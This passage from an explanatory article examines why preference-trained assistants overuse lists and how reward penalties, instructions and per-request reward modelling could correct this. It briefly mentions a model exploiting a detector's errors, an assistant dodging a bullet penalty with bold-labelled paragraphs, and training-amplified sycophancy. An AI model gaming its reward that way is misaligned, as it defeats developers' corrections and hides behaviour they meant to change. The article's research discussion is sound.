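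A revised version applies preference matching only to answers that the reference model considers reasonably likely, and uses an ordinary KL penalty for the rest. With Llama 2 7B, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 in one setting, but perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The average answer also grew from 108 tokens to 254, possibly because there are more ways to write a long text than a short one. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, which is a drawback for anyone who wants less structure.

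### A penalty that only stops growth

Shapira and colleagues ask for the smallest change to the reward that would stop a feature from becoming more common. They worked this out for sycophancy, but it applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Among all policies that use the feature no more than the starting model did, they choose the one closest to what ordinary training would produce. Training reaches it by subtracting a penalty from every answer with the feature. In the notation used earlier, where M₁ and M₀ are the average exponentiated rewards with and without the feature, the penalty is

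β × ln(M₁ / M₀)

or zero if this number is negative. For the 55% preference, M₁ is 7.44 and M₀ is 1, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.2. It cancels the bonus exactly, and lists stay at 20%. Every list loses the same amount, so training still favours good lists over bad ones, and good paragraphs over bad ones.

The penalty has to be accurate. If a developer subtracted 0.4 instead of 0.2, the reward model would score lists 0.2 lower than paragraphs, and optimization would amplify that difference too. Lists would fall from 20% of answers to about 3%, and the assistant would have a new uniform style, with almost every answer in paragraphs.

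Using the starting model as a limit makes sense for sycophancy, where any rise is bad, but it works less well for formatting because the starting model may already use too many lists or too few. A model that copied lists into 80% of its answers would still do so under this limit.

The theorem uses a separate penalty for each prompt, which takes too much computation for large-scale training, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all the relevant prompts. In the earlier case, raters choose lists 75% of the time on half of the prompts and 35% on the other half. If lists start in 20% of answers on both halves, a single penalty of about 1.0 keeps the average at 20%, but lists then appear in 40% of answers where most raters want them and in almost none of the others. Separate penalties wouldn't solve this, since they would keep lists at 20% even where raters choose them 75% of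 the time.

Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the correction. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection. They also warn that agreement is hard to detect and that a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Lists are much easier to detect, but an assistant could avoid a penalty on bullets by putting each item in its own short paragraph with a bold label, which would read much like a bulleted list.

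### Instructions and settings

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and tell it how to format its answers. In Freeburg's test, a single instruction removed nearly all the markdown from twelve models' essays. This remedy takes by far the least effort, and developers can change the instruction in minutes.

A developer's instruction in a system prompt, the text placed before the conversation, applies to everyone who uses that product. A user's style setting applies to all of that user's conversations, and a request in the conversation can cover a single answer. The request is the most precise of the three, but users have to know what they want and remember to ask for it. Someone who wants paragraphs for advice and numbered steps for recipes can't get both from a setting that turns lists off.

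Instructions can include exceptions. OpenAI, for example, told Codex not to mention goblins unless they were relevant. A similar formatting rule might limit lists to steps or separate items, but this is harder to follow than a ban. Freeburg's essays show that models can stop using markdown, but they don't show that models can judge when to use it.

A developer could make a plainer style last without the instruction by generating example answers under the instruction and then training the next model on them without it. If this lowered the starting share of lists from 20% to 5%, the same preference training as before would raise it to 28% instead of 65%.

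Written rules can also guide the people or models that judge answers, but the rules probably have to mention layout. GPT-4 scored answers for UltraFeedback using criteria about content, yet the reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on those scores still strongly favoured lists.

### Fitting the format to the request

It would be better to aim for lists only where they help than for fewer lists overall. The bonus a reward model gives to lists would then have to depend on the question, and it isn't clear that current models have learned much of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that, before their correction, reward models disagreed with people about structure 12.6% of the time. That is no better than always choosing the structured version, which would have disagreed with people only about 10% of the time, because the human majority favoured it in roughly 90% of the pairs.

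The test used short, single-sentence questions, and people may have wanted structure for most of them. A harder test would include equal numbers of requests where people prefer lists and requests where they prefer paragraphs, such as a question about a quarrel with a friend. A reward model that always chose lists would then be wrong half the time. The overall skew rate would matter less than whether the model's choices matched people's choices on each request.

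Developers could teach this distinction by adapting the method of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who added lists to losing answers. They would do the same for requests where people prefer paragraphs, but turn the losing answer into paragraphs where people prefer lists. Because lists would win in some of the added pairs and lose in others, the reward model couldn't fit them with a single bonus or penalty for lists and would have to take the request into account. Most of the effort would go into finding out what people prefer for each kind of request, since a model judge that always favours lists would put the old bias back into the labels.

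If the reward model did learn the difference, strong optimization would help the assistant choose the preferred format more reliably. But where the reward model favored the wrong format for a request, the assistant would use that format nearly every time.
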